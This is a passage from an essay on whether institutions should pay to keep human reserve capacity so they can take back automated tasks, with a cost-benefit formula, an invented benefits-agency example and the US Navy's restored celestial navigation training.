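Even if Davidson and Jedlička are right, their arguments are also reasons to keep reserve capacity. Time to respond is useful only if people can still act. A government that decides in 2040 that it dislikes how software runs its tax system will need staff who understand tax. Likewise, if protesters force a city to switch off software that nobody can replace, they will lose the service. Someone can therefore reject the larger scenario and still think that particular institutions should keep the ability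 to take tasks back.

### A cost-benefit test

How much that ability is worth depends on the task. Suppose an institution keeps reserve capacity for *T* years at a yearly cost of *k*, which includes any performance it gives up so that people can practise. Let *p* be the chance that it will have to take the task back in that time, *L* the loss if it has to and cannot, and *q* the chance that the reserve works when called on. Keeping the reserve pays if:

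*kT* < *pqL*

Without a reserve of people who can take the task back, the expected loss from automation failure is *pL*, where *p* is the probability of a failure and *L* is the loss it would cause. The reserve reduces the expected loss by a share *q*, so an institution should give up performance worth no more than *qpL* to keep the reserve.

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses software to decide claims. The agency estimates a 10% chance of having to withdraw the software within ten years, and a loss of $1 billion if nobody can then decide claims by hand. A practised reserve costs $4 million a year, mostly for staff who decide some claims by hand every week. A decayed reserve costs $1 million a year for old manuals, a spare office and a list of people who last decided a claim long ago. The table gives costs in millions of dollars over ten years.

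| | No reserve | Practised reserve | Decayed reserve | Decayed reserve that managers trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the reserve, *kT* | 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of having to take the task back, *p* | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that the reserve works, *q* | – | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected loss that remains, *p*(1 − *q*)*L* | 100 | 20 | 95 | 142.5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 105 | 152.5 |

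The practised reserve costs $40 million and prevents an expected loss of $80 million, so it is worth keeping. The agency would do better with no reserve than with the decayed one, which costs $10 million and prevents $5 million of expected loss.

In the last column, the managers believe that the decayed reserve has an 80% chance of working, so they feel safe buying cheaper software from a less reliable supplier. The chance of having to take the task back then rises to 15%. They think their total cost is $40 million, but it is more than $150 million. The two reserves might look identical on an organisation chart, and the same false confidence can make a live backup harmful.

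A human fallback can lose skill without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation where people and an automated checker both look for errors. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. With the weakest checker in their numerical example, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors when the checker is working and 75% when it first fails. With the best, it catches 99.3% when the checker is working but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped all routine practice.

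These figures illustrate a model and do not describe any real organisation, but they suggest that *q* may fall as automation improves. In the model, preventing this by keeping enough skill to catch at least half the errors during any interruption would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and would not raise them for the others.

Gan and Gan also show why a promise to retrain people later is a poor substitute. Suppose the organisation loses a tenth of its skill each year and new training takes four years to take effect. To have enough skill throughout, it must start with about 37% more than it needs, because its skill will shrink by a tenth three times before the training takes effect (1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37).

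The value of *q* also depends on whether anyone notices when to take the task back. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose credit-scoring model becomes less accurate as the bank attracts a new kind of customer. The model still processes every application on time, so monitoring that only checks whether it is running finds no problem. A well-trained reserve team would be no use if it learned of the problem only after years of bad loans.

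### Objections to paying for reversibility

Lost performance can lead to deaths today. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about seven fewer cancers a year if its radiologists read 5% of the scans without AI to stay in practice. Defenders of reserve capacity reply that *k* should include this harm, and that the programme could avoid it by having radiologists practise on old scans with known results. That works well for radiology. But where no realistic practice material exists, today's patients take a risk to protect future ones, and the formula does not determine whether that is fair.

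Another objection is that *p* and *L* are guesses. *When Not to Automate* (2026) tries to make such judgements more systematic by scoring each job before an organisation automates it. For example, 40% of the score for lost know-how depends on how hard it is to write down how the job is done, and the rest on how critical it is and how irreversible its loss would be. Scoring jobs this way makes managers ask useful questions, but the weights are also guesses.

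A better answer is to work out how large *p* would have to be. In the benefits example, the practised reserve is worth keeping if the chance of needing it within ten years is above 5%. The agency can judge whether a chance that high is plausible without an exact forecast, by looking at how often similar organisations have lost a supplier or suffered a serious cyberattack.

This answer is unreliable when *L* is enormous. If the possible loss were a thousand times larger, a chance of one in 20,000 would justify the same spending, and if it were humanity's permanent loss of control, almost any chance would justify almost any spending. Somebody could use the same reasoning against reserve capacity by claiming that keeping it might delay a cure that would save billions of people. The test is useful for a hospital or a tax office, but it can't settle how much a civilisation should spend to keep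 control of its own affairs.

Competition is a harder problem. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that always chooses the cheapest way to do a task. Once AI becomes cheaper than a person, even after allowing for its risks, the organisation never goes back to using people unless something else changes, such as regulation or the cost of switching. A company that pays to keep people in reserve may therefore lose business to one that doesn't, long before either needs them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the more value is lost by limiting AI, the more reason people have to get round the limits, and that such limits will probably be mostly stopgaps.

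Within one country, a regulator can make every competitor bear the same cost, as nuclear regulators do by requiring operators to stay in practice. Requiring reserve capacity is also easier to accept than banning the automation because companies can keep using it. Insurers might help by charging lower premiums to firms with a working reserve, but *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) concludes that more insurance money does little to distinguish those firms from others unless insurers inspect how their people actually work.

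The problem remains largely unsolved between countries. Davidson thinks coordination would not be too hard, because only a few governments and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. They would still have to agree on how to share the gains from holding back, and each would have reason to suspect the others of cheating.

Finally, some delegations are useful because they are hard to reverse. A government gives its central bank control of interest rates partly so that ministers cannot cut them before an election. A country that dismantles its warhead factory makes a more credible promise to disarm than one that keeps its factory ready. Taking a task back can also hurt the people automation protected. Danaher describes an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that software can shield minorities from officials' unconscious bias. If so, returning to human discretion could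 bring the bias back.

Defenders of reversibility can answer that a decision may be reversible without being easy to reverse. A parliament can usually end its central bank's independence by changing the law, but it has to do this publicly and it takes time. Reserve capacity suits this kind of arrangement because it is meant to work over months or years. Disarmament is an exception, since keeping the capacity defeats the purpose. The case for reversibility also doesn't settle who should have the power to take a task back, or how difficult the procedure should be.

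### Practice without standing by

An institution can secure reserve capacity most easily while it is still automating a task. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three choices for a company facing rapidly improving AI. If the company deploys the technology immediately, it cannot recover the cost. If it waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own work. If it runs a pilot project, it can learn while postponing the larger decision.

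The same reasoning supports withdrawing staff in stages. A tax office might automate one type of return, keep its experienced staff for a full tax year and let some of them leave only after the software has handled the annual deadline. This costs more in wages, but far less than rehiring people who have retired. However, the fall in the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate suggests that a long pilot may not preserve skills by itself.

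Running a system manually at regular times, as Washington's metro once did every week, keeps operators in practice and shows managers how well they perform. American nuclear regulators set a firm minimum for time on shift, whereas the FAA sets none for manual flying. According to Gan and Gan, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

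An institution can reduce the loss of performance from manual operation by choosing when to do it. A city that practises controlling its traffic lights by hand at six on a Sunday morning will delay few people, but its staff will not learn how to manage rush hour.

Simulators can fill some of that gap. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training. Institutions that mainly make decisions could build a simple simulator from their own archives. Staff would decide old cases and compare their answers with what later happened. But an archive contains only past problems. It may also record an official's decision without showing whether it was right, and staff who practised on such cases would learn to repeat old mistakes.

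A separate trained team may cost less than keeping everyone in practice, but it needs enough people in every role. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a large AI conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by about 60% and its list of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so each handled about 14 papers instead of 12. Similarly, a transport agency could train plenty of reserve drivers but have too few controllers to direct them.

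A team may also have to work differently from the automation it replaces. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the best checker could raise its detection rate at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6% if its staff tolerated false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%. That would mean a lot of unnecessary checking, but it would require no extra skill and could be worthwhile for a few weeks.

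### The US Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy gave up celestial navigation and then decided that it wanted the skill back. A sailor uses a sextant to measure the angle of the sun or stars above the horizon, and works out the ship's position from those measurements. GPS is much easier and more accurate. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the Navy began replacing sextants and paper charts with computers in 2000. Rear Admiral Michael White, the head of Navy training, said that young officers had to learn a complex electronic system and "we don't have infinite training time available".

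The Navy ended fleet-wide training in celestial navigation in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). The Coast Guard Academy also dropped the subject from 2005 to 2008, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. By 2015 the Navy had changed its mind because of the threat of cyberattacks. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who helped run navigation teaching at the Naval Academy, told the Los Angeles Times that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's announcement, noted that an electrical fault or a broken satellite was a more likely cause of failure than an attack.

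The celestial navigation training the Navy restored varied widely. Future officers at the Naval Academy received three hours of "celestial familiarization", mostly from slides, with homework and tests. A spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that they learned the theory but not how to use a sextant. Officers at the Surface Warfare School in Newport, Rhode Island, received 26 hours of lessons that included sextant practice. The Navy had already resumed training for ships' navigators and their assistants in 2011.

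The Academy's course alone would leave the Navy with something close to the decayed reserve in the table. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that one student thought learning to use a sextant at sea could fill a whole year of classes. Still, the lessons may lead some officers to learn more, and nearly 600 midshipmen also encountered celestial navigation on summer training cruises.

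Concentrating the training on fewer people would probably give the Navy a better reserve for the same effort. Giving a class of 1,000 three hours each takes 3,000 hours of student time, enough to give about 115 people the full 26-hour course. A ship needs only a few people who can find its position, so one competent navigator is more useful to it than a dozen officers with three hours of training each.

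A fallback can also be useful without matching the machine. GPS can locate a ship to within yards, but even a skilled celestial navigator may be several miles off, according to HeraldNet. An error of that size would be dangerous near rocks but matters little in the middle of the Pacific. A sextant also shares few weaknesses with GPS, because nobody can hack or jam it, though clouds can make it useless. The Navy could estimate *q* by switching off GPS on a few ships for a day at sea and recording how far off their navigators were, with a safety officer monitoring the true position.

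The Navy probably found it easier to restore celestial navigation training because it changed its mind quickly. Five years after ending the training, it still had sextants, textbooks and many officers who had used both. If it had waited forty years, it might have had to look for teachers among hobby sailors.

### Equipment, records and laws that lapse

Trained people also need equipment or records to work with, such as the hand controls in Ukraine's substations or Norsk Hydro's paper files. For an organisation that works mainly with software, the equivalents are copies of its data in a format other systems can read, written rules for deciding cases, and a contract that lets it leave its supplier. These cost little to arrange at the start but are much harder to get once the supplier knows its customer cannot leave.

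British financial regulators already require something similar. According to Shelby, firms must identify their important services, set the longest tolerable disruption for each, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. These requirements apply to services that depend on AI. Shelby argues that a fallback that exists only in a document should not count, and that firms must staff and rehearse it.

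Shelby also warns that many firms depend on the same few AI suppliers. If one failed, the firms would all need their fallbacks on the same day, much as Waymo's cars all needed remote staff during the blackout. A plan to hire temporary workers or switch to a rival supplier might work for one bank but not for fifty at once. The regulator should therefore test some firms' fallbacks at the same time.

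A legislature can keep the legal power to withdraw a delegation by making it expire unless the legislature votes to renew it. Such laws have a mixed record. The act that governs Britain's armed forces lapses unless Parliament renews it, which Parliament does routinely. But in the United States, several surveillance powers introduced after the September 11 attacks expired in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on renewing them.

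Legislators can let surveillance powers lapse without stopping any public service, but if only software can pay pensions, they will have to renew the law that allows it, whatever they think of the software. To give themselves a real choice, they could require the pensions agency to pay a sample of pensions without the software before each renewal vote, and to publish how long it took and how many payments were wrong.
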